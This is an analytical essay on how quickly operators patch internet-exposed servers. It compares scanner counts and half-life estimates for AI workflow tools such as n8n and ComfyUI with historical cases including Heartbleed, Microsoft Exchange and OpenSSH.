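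The most recent count, from April 2026, is in Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026), which reports over 1,000 exposed ComfyUI servers after many honeypots were removed. Censys also recovered the results of the attackers' own scan for machines on which to mine cryptocurrency.

| Date | Source | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
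| April 2025 | Hou and colleagues | Services listed in FOFA | 15,219 |
| June 2025 | UpGuard | Shodan results, including login pages and honeypots | About 2,800 |
| June 2025 | UpGuard | Working servers without a login | 60 |
| Spring 2026 | Attackers' log, via Censys | ComfyUI servers among about 6,400 cloud addresses | 624 |
| April 2026 | Censys | Exposed servers without known honeypots | Over 1,000 |

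None of these sources breaks down its results by version. The rise from 60 to over 1,000 doesn't show that exposure grew, because UpGuard and Censys used different methods. UpGuard opened the pages to check that they worked, while Censys filtered its search results.

The same caution applies to the attackers' numbers. They had a list of 105,210 addresses and found ComfyUI on almost 10% of those they contacted. At that rate, the whole list would contain over 10,000 ComfyUI servers, about ten times Censys's count for the entire internet. Either the attackers started with a part of the list that had unusually many ComfyUI servers, or many of the 624 they found were honeypots, which Censys says were common in the attackers' logs.

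Of the 624 servers, 359 (58%) had the Manager installed. The attackers' tool marked 214 as vulnerable, and 80 already had a custom node that it could exploit. Censys and The Hacker News (2026) call the underlying problem a misconfiguration. Some custom nodes run whatever Python code a user enters, which can be useful on a private machine but is dangerous on a server that accepts work from anyone. A server could have the newest release of ComfyUI, the Manager and every custom node, and still be among the 80.

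## Langflow, Flowise and n8n under active attack

Attacks should give operators a stronger reason to upgrade than an advisory alone. Langflow, Flowise and n8n, tools for building AI agents and automated workflows, are a good test of this because their servers often store access keys for other services, which attracts attackers. According to Censys, CISA lists four Langflow flaws as exploited.

Measuring how quickly operators patch requires at least two counts of unpatched servers by the same scanner. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes daily scan results, made two counts for one n8n flaw within days of its disclosure.

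### An n8n flaw disclosed 50 days after its fix

CVE-2026-21858, nicknamed Ni8mare, has the maximum severity score of 10. Cyera, which also found Bleeding Llama in Ollama, discovered the flaw. It affects n8n servers with certain web forms that accept file uploads. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) explains that these forms did not check the type of data they received. A stranger could therefore overwrite an internal record to read any file on the server and, in some cases, run code.

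The fix, version 1.121.0, came out on 18 November 2025. The developers published their advisory on 7 January 2026. The official CVE record, MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (2026), followed minutes before midnight UTC that day.

| Date | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Fix release | 0 |
| 7 January 2026 | Advisory and CVE record | 50 |
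| 9 January 2026 | First Shadowserver count | 52 |
| 11 January 2026 | Second Shadowserver count | 54 |
| 7 February 2026 | First confirmed exploitation | 81 |

The last date comes from *CVE-2026-21858 (GCVE-0-2026-21858)* (2026), an entry in a database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Attackers may have started earlier. The Bangladeshi government's response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, reported 35 apparently unpatched servers as of 11 January, and exploit attempts involving some of them, in *Critical Vulnerability in n8n (CVE-2026-21858) affects Hosts in Bangladesh*. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, saw a botnet attack its n8n decoys in mid-January, though possibly through another flaw.

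### 45,000 fewer vulnerable servers in a weekend

Shadowserver first found more than 105,000 vulnerable n8n instances out of over 230,000, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, which dates the count only to "Friday". That must have been 9 January, the only Friday between the disclosure and the second count. TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* gives the second count as 59,559 on Sunday 11 January. The half-life formula gives

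h = 2 · ln 2 / ln(105,000 / 59,559) ≈ 2.4 days

If all 230,000 servers had been vulnerable when the fix came out and none had joined or left since, the half-life over the first 52 days would have been about 46 days. The decline over the weekend would then have been 19 times faster.

This could mean that operators rushed to upgrade after learning of a flaw with the highest possible severity score. A hosting company can upgrade thousands of customers' servers at once. But operators could also have taken the servers offline, or Shadowserver could have changed how it identified n8n or decided which servers were vulnerable. Two more numbers would help distinguish between these explanations.

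| Explanation for the drop | All exposed n8n servers | Servers on 1.121.0 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Operators upgraded | No change | 45,000 more |
| Operators took vulnerable servers offline | 45,000 fewer | No change |
| Shadowserver stopped counting some old releases as vulnerable | No change | No change |
| Shadowserver removed false matches for n8n | 45,000 fewer | No change |

Without these numbers, there is only indirect evidence, which makes it doubtful that upgrades alone explain the drop. Operators would have had to patch about 43% of the vulnerable servers between a Friday and a Sunday, when many companies avoid changing their systems. It is at least as hard to believe that they took that many servers off the public internet over the same weekend. Confirmed attacks can't explain the drop either, because Cybersecurity Dive reported no evidence of exploitation even after the count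 had fallen. Publicity might explain part of it, as might the publicly available attack code that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* mentions.

A change in the version range could have produced the same drop overnight. TechRadar lists the affected releases as 1.65.0 up to but excluding 1.121.0, whereas Censys lists everything below 1.121.0. If Shadowserver switched from the wider range to the narrower one, servers older than 1.65.0 would have disappeared from its count without being patched or taken offline. This would explain the whole drop only if those servers made up about a fifth of all exposed n8n instances. That is a large share, but possible for software that people install and forget.

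Shadowserver does rely on version numbers for several other products. Its *CRITICAL* (2021), a regularly updated description of its reports on vulnerable web services, warns that some of these checks can produce false positives. Shadowserver has also kept changing its n8n scans. In a later post, it announced that it was expanding them and linked to results for seven flaws.

A correction to the scan seems at least as likely to explain the fall in the count as a rush to upgrade, and both may have contributed. The 2.4-day half-life therefore describes Shadowserver's count and isn't a reliable measure of how fast n8n operators patch.

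### The count on 5 February

Shadowserver counted 24,607 vulnerable n8n instances on 5 February, but according to SC Media this count was for a different flaw, CVE-2025-68613, so it isn't a third point in the Ni8mare series. CVE-2025-68613 lets someone who can edit workflows run commands on the server. An attacker can combine the two flaws by using Ni8mare to steal sensitive data and then CVE-2025-68613 to take control.

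If nearly the same servers had both flaws, the fall from 59,559 to 24,607 in 25 days would imply a half-life of about 20 days. That is more believable for upgrades than 2.4 days, but nobody has checked how many servers had both flaws.

heise online's *n8n* reports that Shadowserver measured exposure to Ni8mare from late December to early February. The start date is odd, because MITRE's record shows that nobody reserved the CVE number until 5 January. Either Shadowserver applied the new label to older scans or the series belongs to CVE-2025-68613, which was already public in December.

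These counts can't show whether known attacks speed up patching. CISA added CVE-2025-68613 to its list of exploited flaws and gave federal agencies a deadline in March, so the count from 5 February probably came before the listing. For Ni8mare, both firm counts came before the first confirmed exploitation. Testing this would require weekly counts before and after each event, with the same version range throughout.

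### Why one scanner's repeated counts are worth more

For all their problems, two counts by Shadowserver are still more useful than single counts by different scanners. Every scanner misses some servers. If it finds a constant fraction c of the vulnerable ones, it records c·V₀ at first and c·Vt later, and the fraction cancels out:

ln(c·V₀ / c·Vt) = ln(V₀ / Vt)

The half-life is then correct even if the scanner finds only a tenth of the servers. With two scanners that find different fractions, c₁ and c₂, an error remains:

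ln(c₁·V₀ / c₂·Vt) = ln(V₀ / Vt) + ln(c₁ / c₂)

This error would be large for n8n. Shadowserver counted over 230,000 exposed instances, while Censys reported just over 26,000, about a ninth as many. If someone used Shadowserver's count for Friday and Censys's for Sunday, the formula would give a half-life of about 15 hours even if no server had changed, because the two scanners' counts differ.

The fraction also has to stay constant from one scan to the next, and repeated counts by one company don't guarantee that. Censys's own figures for n8n are hard to reconcile:

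| Date | What Censys counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Instances potentially vulnerable to CVE-2025-68613 | Over 100,000 |
| January 2026 | All exposed hosts | Over 26,000 |
| July 2026 | All exposed hosts | 113,926 |

The number of potentially vulnerable instances in December was almost four times the total number of hosts a month later. Censys may have included servers listed by domain name in one count but not the other, as it did in one of its Ollama studies. Whatever the reason, the difference between the first two rows does not show that operators withdrew 74,000 servers.

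CyberScoop's *Researchers rush to warn defenders of max-severity defect in n8n* cites Cyera's estimate that Ni8mare affected about 100,000 servers. This is close to Shadowserver's Friday count, but a single figure can't show whether the number was falling.

Even an accurate count of servers on old releases overstates how many an attacker could enter through Ni8mare, because the attack requires a suitable form. King (2026) reports in *The Ni8mare Test* that the security company Horizon3.ai checked its customers' systems and found none that attackers could exploit this way, including those on affected releases. These customers are probably better protected than the average n8n operator, but the result shows that the number of servers on affected releases can be much higher than the number attackers could exploit.

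### Three-quarters vulnerable again by July

The July figure comes from the annual *State of the Internet* report that Censys (2026) released on 14 October. Censys could read the version on 89% of the 113,926 n8n hosts, and 76,991 of those ran a release affected by at least one critical flaw. Hinton (2026) explains in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* that Censys considered flaws with a severity score of 9.0 or higher that were disclosed between December 2025 and May 2026.

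Among exposed n8n servers with a readable version, 76.1% were unpatched. Leaving out flaws that require particular settings lowers the share only slightly, to 75.9%. About 12,800 other servers did not show their version, so the unpatched share of all exposed n8n servers could be anywhere from 68% to 79%.

As with the survey of 21 projects, the high share doesn't prove that operators never upgrade. The median server was 103 releases behind the newest one, but n8n's developers publish so often that this gap was only about four months. Half of the servers with a readable version therefore ran a release from about March 2026 or later, well after the fix for Ni8mare. If version order roughly follows release dates, at most about 50,600 of these servers could still have been vulnerable to that flaw.

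Many operators had therefore installed or upgraded n8n after the January warnings and were vulnerable again by summer. Researchers had disclosed more than 80 n8n flaws in about nine months, roughly two a week, though most were probably less serious than Ni8mare.

As with ComfyUI, add-ons can make a server unsafe even if its core program is up to date. In January, attackers published malicious n8n add-ons disguised as ordinary integrations, and at least eight of them stole credentials while workflows ran. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI*, notes that the Censys findings do not show that the affected servers are exploitable, though about 67% of them exposed n8n's port directly, with no protective program in front.

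In the same report, Censys measured patching speed for only four conventional products. It tracked them from January 2024 to May 2026 and, for some, calculated how many returning servers had moved to a newer release each month. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* that upgrades of one product, Cleo's file-transfer software, rose sharply after attackers became involved. For n8n, the Censys report gives the mix of versions on one date but no monthly upgrade rate.

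### New servers can cancel out upgrades

The number of exposed AI servers is also growing quickly. Censys found 44 AI-related products on 164,088 IP addresses in October 2025 and on 267,915 in July 2026, an increase of 63%. An earlier Censys preview, which covered 43 tools, gave totals roughly a tenth higher (about 183,000 and over 294,000) but a similar growth rate.

Much of the growth came from OpenClaw, a new AI agent that people run on their own machines. It got its first control panel on 5 January 2026. Censys saw two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 on 7 April. By July, the number had fallen to just over 54,000, still about half of the total increase in AI exposure since October. Without OpenClaw, exposure would have grown by about 30%, assuming that few of its servers ran another tool on the list.

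Langflow had been around for longer, but the number of exposed Langflow servers still grew by 169% in nine months, according to the Censys preview. Langflow also accumulated 18 CVEs between 2024 and 2026, 14 of them with a severity score above 8.0. The growth figure does not show how many servers lacked the fix for any particular CVE, such as CVE-2025-3248 or CVE-2026-33017.

At this rate of growth, even a reliable unpatched share would say little about how operators behave. Suppose all 1,000 original servers have a flaw when its fix comes out, and compare two invented outcomes nine months later:

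| | Nobody upgrades | Half of the operators upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Original servers still vulnerable | 1,000 | 500 |
| New servers | 1,690 | 1,690 |
| New servers set up on an old release | 0 | 507 (30%) |
| All vulnerable servers | 1,000 | 1,007 |
| Unpatched share | 37.2% | 37.4% |

A scan would find nearly the same number and share of vulnerable servers in both cases. In the first, the share falls from 100% to 37% entirely through dilution. In the second, half of the operators follow the advisory, but people installing from old templates add vulnerable servers as fast as those operators fix theirs.

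Warnings or automatic updates might help if existing operators aren't upgrading, but if newcomers are starting with old releases, it would be more effective to correct the installation guides and ready-made packages they use.

### Exposed, without a login, or unpatched

Attackers don't always need an old release, because some AI tools can be used without logging in. The security company Intruder searched for such tools, and Marr reports in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* that the results varied widely from tool to tool. Intruder chose its targets partly by searching for web addresses with names such as "ai" or "llm", so the totals cover only part of the internet.

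| Tool | Exposed | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | About 32% |
| Langflow | Over 300 | 25 | About 8% |
| Flowise | Over 2,650 | 92 | About 3.5% |
| Open WebUI | Over 12,000 | 24 | About 0.2% |

None of these figures counts unpatched servers, so 92 is the number of open Flowise servers, not the number vulnerable to CVE-2025-59528, one of Flowise's known flaws. The contrast between missing logins and known flaws is largest for Open WebUI. Almost none of its servers in Intruder's sample lacked a login, but 76% of Open WebUI services in the separate survey of 21 projects had at least one known flaw.

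Marr found an open Flowise server that revealed the complete design of a company's chatbot service and a list of its stored credentials, though Flowise hid the credentials' values. A stranger could still have tried to use the connected services through the chatbot's tools.

Intruder also checked the versions of one AI tool, which Marr does not name. More than 90% of the sampled servers had serious known flaws. When the team looked again a week later, researchers had disclosed a new flaw overnight that let attackers run code, and the unpatched share had risen to 100%.

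## Web and mail servers after emergency fixes

Nobody seems to have published a series of counts for Langflow, Flowise or n8n that runs for months after a serious flaw became public. The best such records for conventional servers cover two flaws in encryption software, one in Microsoft's mail server and one in a framework for building websites. All four flaws were widely publicized, so the counts show how operators behave in an emergency, not during ordinary updating.

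### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and the server's private encryption key. OpenSSL's developers disclosed it and released the fix on the same day, 7 April 2014, so the patch lag is the same whether it is counted from the disclosure or the fix.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, repeatedly scanned the million most popular websites and random samples of all public internet addresses. They tested for the flaw itself by sending a harmless request that vulnerable servers answered and patched ones ignored. This test recognises fixes backported to older software versions, which a version check would miss. A fault in the scanner made it wrongly report an estimated 6.5% to 10.5% of hosts as safe, but such an error does not affect the half-life if it stays constant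 across scans.

The scans began two days after disclosure, so the team had to estimate how many sites were vulnerable at the start. In the first scan, 60% of the popular sites that used HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, supported the feature that contained the flaw. Of those, 91% ran web server software that could be affected, which gives an upper limit of about 55%. The team also used older data on encryption standards that OpenSSL had added in the same release as the flaw. About 33% of sites supported those standards, and 73% of those sites ran affected software, which gives a lower limit of 24%.

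By 9 April the share had fallen to 11.5%, and by 4 June to 3.1%. These measurements confirm the earlier calculation from rounded figures, which gave a half-life of 21 to 45 hours at first, depending on the starting share, and then about 30 days.

Neither half-life describes the whole period. About 14,000 of the roughly 450,000 HTTPS sites in the top million were still vulnerable in June, whereas a constant half-life of 45 hours would have left none. Fitting a single half-life to the first and last readings gives 14 to 20 days, which is too slow for the first days. At that rate, at least 22% of sites would still have been vulnerable after two days, about twice the real share.

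A fast start and a long tail are what one would expect if some operators are quick and others slow. Suppose a fraction A of the vulnerable servers has a half-life of a days and the rest, B, has a half-life of b days. The fraction still vulnerable is then

S(t) = A · 2^(−t/a) + B · 2^(−t/b)

If 90% of unpatched servers have a half-life of 2 days and the other 10% have a half-life of 100 days, the overall half-life is 2.3 days at first. Between day 14 and day 58 it is about 80 days, even though no operator has changed their habits, because nearly all the servers in the faster group have already been patched.

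At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable to Heartbleed at first, but only five still were 22 hours after disclosure, and none after 48 hours. Devices such as printers, cameras and network storage made up 56% of the 588,686 hosts still vulnerable on 24 April. Their owners probably had no fix to install, so much of the remaining exposure had little to do with careless operators.

Durumeric and colleagues also report that 73% of the hosts vulnerable on 9 April were patched within a month of disclosure. If the same rate applies to popular sites, the unpatched 27% would be 3.1% of all HTTPS sites in the top million, the same share that was still vulnerable on 4 June. That would mean hardly any of these sites were patched in the four weeks before 4 June.

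### A few hosting companies can bend the curve

Across the whole internet, the decline was much less smooth.

| Period in 2014 | Vulnerable share of all HTTPS servers | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 22 April | 6.0% to 4.6% | About 34 days |
| 22 to 23 April | 4.6% to 2.6% | About 29 hours |
| 23 April to 4 June | 2.6% to 1.9% | About 93 days |

The sudden drop in the second row came mainly from a few hosting companies. Ten networks had 57% of the vulnerable servers on 9 April but only 8.6% of all HTTPS servers. One company, Minotavar Computers, had 18.5% of the vulnerable servers and patched them within about a day. A steep fall in the number of vulnerable servers can therefore result from decisions by a few companies rather than thousands of separate decisions.

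A second team scanned all public addresses on four consecutive days. Kudelski Security's *Heartbleed, let's patch the internet* (2014) reports 1,762,470 vulnerable servers on 10 April, or 6.0% of all servers using HTTPS. This is close to the 2.0 million that Durumeric and colleagues had estimated the day before.

By 13 April, Kudelski Security's count had fallen to 1,465,879. The half-life calculated from each pair of consecutive days rose from 7 days to 11 and then 29. The last two readings fell on a weekend, which probably exaggerates the slowdown, but the quick phase was clearly ending within a week of disclosure. The total number of HTTPS servers changed by less than 2% over the four days, so dilution had almost no effect.

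### Debian's weak keys

In 2006, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, changed its copy of OpenSSL and accidentally removed almost all the randomness from the encryption keys it generated. This left only 294,912 possible keys of any given size. An attacker could compute them all within days, look up the one a server was using, and impersonate that server. The flaw became public in May 2008.

Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, contacted more than 50,000 web servers about once a day for 173 days, starting four days after disclosure. They took the addresses from traffic at a university in San Diego, so the sample leans towards sites that people use. They found weak keys on 751 servers and report that 30% of the servers vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable at the end. By their counts, 507 were fixed, 206 were still vulnerable and 38 no longer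 responded, so the share was between 27% and 32%, depending on how many of the unresponsive servers were still vulnerable.

The 30% implies a half-life of about 100 days. Yilek and colleagues cite half-lives of 10 to 20 days for the fast phase of patching after ordinary critical flaws. When they grouped servers that shared a certificate, and so probably an owner, 49% of the groups were still unfixed at the end. Operators with many servers fixed them faster, so the unfixed share is lower when counted by server than by owner.

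The scan could not show whether a server had the fixed version of OpenSSL. It recorded only the server's key, and installing the fix did not change existing keys. An operator who installed the fix on the first day but kept the old key could still have been vulnerable six months later.

Replacing the key usually meant replacing the certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a key belongs to a website. The operator had to generate a new key, apply to the authority, install the new certificate and have the old one revoked. Each step took longer than a software update, and one depended on the authority.

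The benefit was also less obvious because most browsers didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked, so an attacker who had already worked out the old key could keep impersonating the site. Yilek and colleagues suggest that delaying may therefore have been rational for some operators.

Up to about half of the replacements on vulnerable servers could have been ordinary renewals rather than responses to the flaw. Certificates expire after a year or two, and 34% of all the servers in the survey got a new one during the 173 days. In at least 24 cases, a certificate authority issued a new certificate for the same weak key, which left the server vulnerable.

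Heartbleed allows a more direct comparison, since operators were supposed to patch OpenSSL and then replace their certificates in case someone had stolen the key. Operators patched 73% of vulnerable hosts within a month, but only 10.1% of the vulnerable popular sites replaced the certificate. Of the sites that did, 14% kept the old key, which gave them no protection if it had been stolen, so fewer than 9% of the vulnerable popular sites switched to a new key. Operators may have been less worried than in 2008, because with Heartbleed they knew only that the key could have been stolen.

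*Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 count of 31,111 servers that still used weak Debian keys for SSH, a protocol for remote logins, about five years after the flaw behind them became public. These were only 0.34% of the SSH servers with the relevant type of key.

### Microsoft Exchange

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released fixes for several flaws in Exchange, a mail server that organisations run on their own machines. Attackers were already using the flaws, which together let them take control of a server. Microsoft worked with RiskIQ, a company that scans the internet, to count the servers at risk.

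Microsoft's *Protecting on-premises Exchange Servers against recent attacks* (2021) gives the first three figures in the table. The last comes from *Microsoft*, Cimpanu's news report on the company's announcement of 22 March.

| Date in 2021 | Servers at risk | Half-life since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Nearly 400,000 (all Exchange servers) | |
| 9 March | Just over 100,000 | About 3.5 days from the fix release |
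| 12 March | About 82,000 | About 10 days |
| 22 March | About 30,000 | About 7 days |

The first half-life assumes that every Exchange server was vulnerable when the fixes came out. Microsoft's *Analyzing attacks taking advantage of the Exchange Server vulnerabilities* (2021) confirms the last figure in the series. It reports that more than 92% of known Exchange addresses were "patched or mitigated", which would leave fewer than 32,000 out of 400,000 still exposed.

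MSPoweruser's *Microsoft says 92% of Exchange servers patched against Hafnium exploit* quotes Microsoft's claim of a "43% improvement" in the last week, but according to Cimpanu, the number of unpatched servers fell from 69,500 to about 30,000, a drop of 57%. Microsoft may have confused the drop with the 43% of servers that were still unpatched, or it may have used a different starting figure.

Patching normally slows down with time, but here it sped up after 12 March. Microsoft was making it easier. On 11 March it released a last set of updates for old, unsupported versions, after which its updates covered more than 95% of the versions exposed to the internet. On 15 March it released a one-click tool (Microsoft, 2021) that blocked one of the flaws and searched for signs of known attacks. Microsoft also added the same protection to its Defender antivirus program.

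The timing suggests that these measures helped, but other explanations are possible. Yilek and colleagues describe an earlier OpenSSL flaw that operators patched in two waves, one after the announcement and another after the release of a worm. Exchange operators may similarly have reacted to news of ransomware.

The US government also claimed some of the credit. Anne Neuberger, a White House security adviser, said the administration had pressed Microsoft to make the fix easier, and the tool appeared a few days later. If the pressure produced the tool, it helped operators everywhere, but there is no sign of an additional effect on American operators. About 10,000 of 120,000 servers in the United States (8.3%) were still at risk on 22 March, compared with about 7.1% in the rest of the world.

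The 92% counts both patched servers and those protected only by the one-click tool, which still ran a vulnerable release. Nobody published separate numbers for the two groups. In SANS's *NewsBites Drilldown for the Week Ending 26 March 2021* (2021), Johannes Ullrich pointed out another problem with the figure, that attackers might have closed the hole themselves to keep rivals out. Microsoft did find a server on which the criminals behind the Lemon Duck botnet had removed other intruders and then blocked one of the flaws with a legitimate script.

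The fix also did not remove intruders who were already inside. Between 26 and 31 March, Shadowserver (2021) looked for web shells, small programs that let an attacker return, and reported them at 34,647 addresses. Its search included servers it had since found to be patched. The total is higher than Microsoft's number of servers still at risk.

Even with these reservations, operators reacted unusually fast. For an earlier, similarly dangerous Exchange flaw, CVE-2020-0688, Cimpanu cites Rapid7 data showing that only 39% of servers had the patch by October 2020, about eight months after its release. That is a half-life of roughly 11 months. The software was the same and many of the operators must have been too, so the faster patching probably came from the publicity, the attacks and the easier fix.

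### React2Shell

The most recent of the four flaws, CVE-2025-55182, is in React Server Components, which let websites built with the React framework run part of their code on the server. A stranger could run commands on that server by sending a single web request. Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution* dates the disclosure to 3 December 2025.

React is built into each website's code, so upgrading the machine's operating system doesn't patch it. According to ThaiCERT's *"React2Shell" Vulnerability Actively Exploited* (2025), developers have to update React, rebuild the whole application and put the new version online. A company has to do this separately for each of its sites, and if a site's developer has left, there may be nobody who can do it.

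BleepingComputer (2025) reported on 6 December that Shadowserver had counted over 77,000 vulnerable addresses, and TechCentral.ie's *State-linked groups target critical vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) later put the count at more than 77,600. By 8 December it had more than doubled, which Cyber Security News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server Components Vulnerability* attributes to improvements in Shadowserver's scans. Patch Day Alert's *React2Shell turned every Next.js App Router deployment into a pre-auth RCE target* gives a figure for 11 December, and The Hacker News' *RondoDox Botnet* (2026) gives one for the end of the month.

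| Date in December 2025 | Vulnerable addresses | Half-life since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| By the 6th | More than 77,600 | |
| 8th | Over 165,000 | None, because the method changed |
| 11th | Over 137,200 | About 11 days |
| 31st | About 90,300 | About 33 days |

The early scans found less than half of the vulnerable servers, which is why the count in the last row is 16% higher than in the first, a month earlier. From 8 December on, the figures show the familiar slowdown. The 11 December count is second-hand, but without it the half-life over the remaining 23 days is still about 26 days.

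The 165,000 addresses hosted more than 644,000 vulnerable domains, almost four per address. One developer may be responsible for many domains, and one address may host many developers' sites, so neither number measures how many people had to act.

Some reports from the second week suggest faster patching, but the unpatched share they give is probably of some total other than the 165,000 vulnerable addresses. ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025), dated 12 December, describes the 165,000 addresses as being at risk, "with over half still unpatched". CyberScoop's *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims* also reports that half of the vulnerable instances had no patch. But the 165,000 was supposed to exclude patched addresses already. If half of them had since been fixed, about 82,000 would have been left, far fewer than the 137,200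 from the day before.

CISA brought the deadline for US federal agencies forward from 26 December to 12 December because of the attacks. Agencies run only a small part of the world's websites, so the earlier deadline can't have had much direct effect on the count.

There is little information about servers that stay unpatched long after a fix. AlgeriaTech wrote in 2026 that hundreds of servers were still unpatched after four months. Its only figure comes from Cisco's security researchers, who found that one group of attackers had broken into at least 766 hosts. That is a count of victims, and the number of vulnerable servers may have been much higher.

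### Does a direct warning help?

Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric and colleagues began emailing operators who had not patched. They took the vulnerable hosts from their 24 April scan and left out devices that owners probably couldn't patch, as well as addresses registered to Amazon and RIPE, which don't manage the machines themselves. They looked up the email address for reporting abuse for the remaining hosts, about 150,000, and divided these contacts at random into two groups. They emailed one group on 28 April and used the other as a control until emailing it on 7 May.

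| Time after the first emails | Warned group that had begun patching | Group not yet warned |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, the warned group's patching rate was 12.7 percentage points higher than the other group's, or 47% higher in relative terms. Because the team assigned the groups at random, the emails almost certainly caused the difference. The effect of reading a warning may be slightly larger, since at least 197 of the 2,308 contacts in the warned group never received one.

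However, the team counted a contact as having begun to patch if just one of its hosts was fixed. A hosting company with 1,000 vulnerable servers could therefore count as having begun to patch while 999 were still vulnerable. Another of the team's measurements suggests that this way of counting matters. Among vulnerable hosts that kept the same certificate and the scanner could reliably retest, only 0.36% became safe between 24 April and 1 May. Although this figure excludes operators who patched and replaced their certificate at the same time, and includes devices without a fix, it is far smaller than the shares in the table.

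The experiment also can't show whether warnings raise the number of operators who eventually patch, because the second group was later emailed too. It then caught up with the first, and both levelled off at around 57% patched. The warnings may only have made operators patch sooner, though that would still give attackers less time.

Most of the slow operators seem to have known about Heartbleed. All 17 who answered a short survey already knew about it and had taken some action. They most commonly explained the remaining vulnerable hosts by saying that they didn't control those machines or had missed them in their own scans. A list of specific addresses is useful to operators who missed machines, even if they already know about the bug. However, the sample is very small, and people who answer such surveys are probably more attentive than most.

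Shadowserver now sends free daily reports on vulnerable machines to more than 9,000 organisations and 201 national response teams. Many of the operators in its React2Shell and n8n counts may therefore have received a warning, but without a control group like the one in 2014, nobody can tell how much faster they patched as a result.

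## Routine updating of conventional servers

Patching during Heartbleed and the other emergencies sets too high a baseline for AI software, because most flaws never make the news. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a Bitsight study, cites a CISA estimate that attackers had used less than 4% of all known flaws. Long-running studies of ordinary software give a better idea of how operators handle flaws that are not emergencies.

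### Five years of OpenSSH versions

Most Linux servers use OpenSSH for remote logins. For *Longitudinal Study of Internet-Facing OpenSSH Update Patterns* (2022), West and Moore took roughly weekly snapshots from Censys's scans between October 2015 and December 2020. They focused on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, because its OpenSSH banner usually shows which of Ubuntu's own patches a server has. In the scan of 8 August 2020, 4.8 million of the 14.7 million OpenSSH servers ran Ubuntu.

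A typical banner contains "OpenSSH_7.6p1 Ubuntu-4ubuntu0.3". The first half identifies an OpenSSH release dated 3 October 2017, and the second half identifies a package that Ubuntu published on 4 March 2019. Ubuntu backports security fixes to the old release without changing its number, so a scanner that reads only the first half makes the software look 517 days older than it is.

For each server, West and Moore calculated how long ago a newer version had replaced the one it was running. On a single day, 80% of the Ubuntu servers were more than three years out of date when judged by the OpenSSH release alone, but about 80% were current when judged by Ubuntu's patches.

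West and Moore conclude that about 80% of the servers apply patches immediately, but a single snapshot can't show how quickly they were patched. The last backport in their table of security fixes came out in February 2019, 18 months before the snapshot. The table covers only flaws published by the end of 2019, so Ubuntu may have released later patches. If it didn't, an operator who took a year to install the February fix would still have looked up to date.

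### Waiting for Ubuntu's fix

The weekly series shows more clearly what prompts operators to upgrade. OpenSSH's developers and Ubuntu released their fixes for CVE-2016-10009 more than a year apart.

| Event | Date | Days since OpenSSH's fix |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH fix release | 19 December 2016 | 0 |
| CVE publication | 4 January 2017 | 16 |
| Ubuntu backport | 22 January 2018 | 399 |

The number of vulnerable Ubuntu servers kept growing until Ubuntu released the backport. Operators then quickly patched more than a million machines. An operator who installed the backport the day after its release had a patch lag of 400 days if measured from OpenSSH's fix, but one day if measured from Ubuntu's.

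West and Moore found the same pattern for other flaws. Upgrades surged when Ubuntu released a backport, not when the CVE or OpenSSH's own fix came out. Most of these operators evidently rely on Ubuntu to deliver fixes. The speed of the surges suggests that many servers install patches automatically, though West and Moore did not examine this.

Ubuntu released backports for 20 flaws, a median of 12 days after the CVE. For eight of those flaws the backport took more than 80 days, and for four of the eight it took 383 days. Seven other flaws never got a backport, and people in the field disputed whether one of these was a vulnerability.

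As a result, nearly every Ubuntu server had at least one published OpenSSH flaw for most of the period, however careful its operator was. West and Moore therefore also measured how many servers lacked fixes that Ubuntu had already released. In their summary, 40% to 80% of servers lacked at least one such fix at any given time, though their weekly data range from 100% on the day of a new backport down to almost 20% at one point in early 2018. Operators fell behind when several backports came out in quick succession.

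Servers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, about a third of the total, were more often up to date than the rest. Their operators may be more careful, but people also often create and delete cloud machines, and a new machine usually starts from a recent copy of Ubuntu. West and Moore counted addresses at each date without following individual servers, so their data can't distinguish upgrades from replacements.

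Their method also doesn't work for every version of Linux. Red Hat's systems use backports extensively but leave the patch level out of the banner. In the informal *SSH servers survey in spring 2024* (2024), the most common banner was a bare "OpenSSH_7.4", which appeared on 16,467 of about 65,000 hosts. That banner doesn't show whether a server has every available fix or none.

### What nginx/1.18.0 means on an AI server

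The same problem affects nginx, a web server that operators often put in front of an AI program to handle encryption or logins. Hou and colleagues recorded the web-server headers of the AI services in their survey and found "nginx/1.18.0 (ubuntu)" on 7,242 of them. They report this as 43%, which implies a base of roughly 16,900 services, but it is 2.3% of the 320,102 services in the survey. More than 90,000 returned only a generic server name.

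The header names Ubuntu but not the patch level. Suppose a flaw affects every nginx release before 1.20.1, and Ubuntu adds the fix to its own copy of 1.18.0:

| Software on the server | Header | Has the flaw? | Result of a version match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu's 1.18.0 without the backport | nginx/1.18.0 (Ubuntu) | Yes | Vulnerable |
| Ubuntu's 1.18.0 with the backport | nginx/1.18.0 (Ubuntu) | No | Vulnerable |
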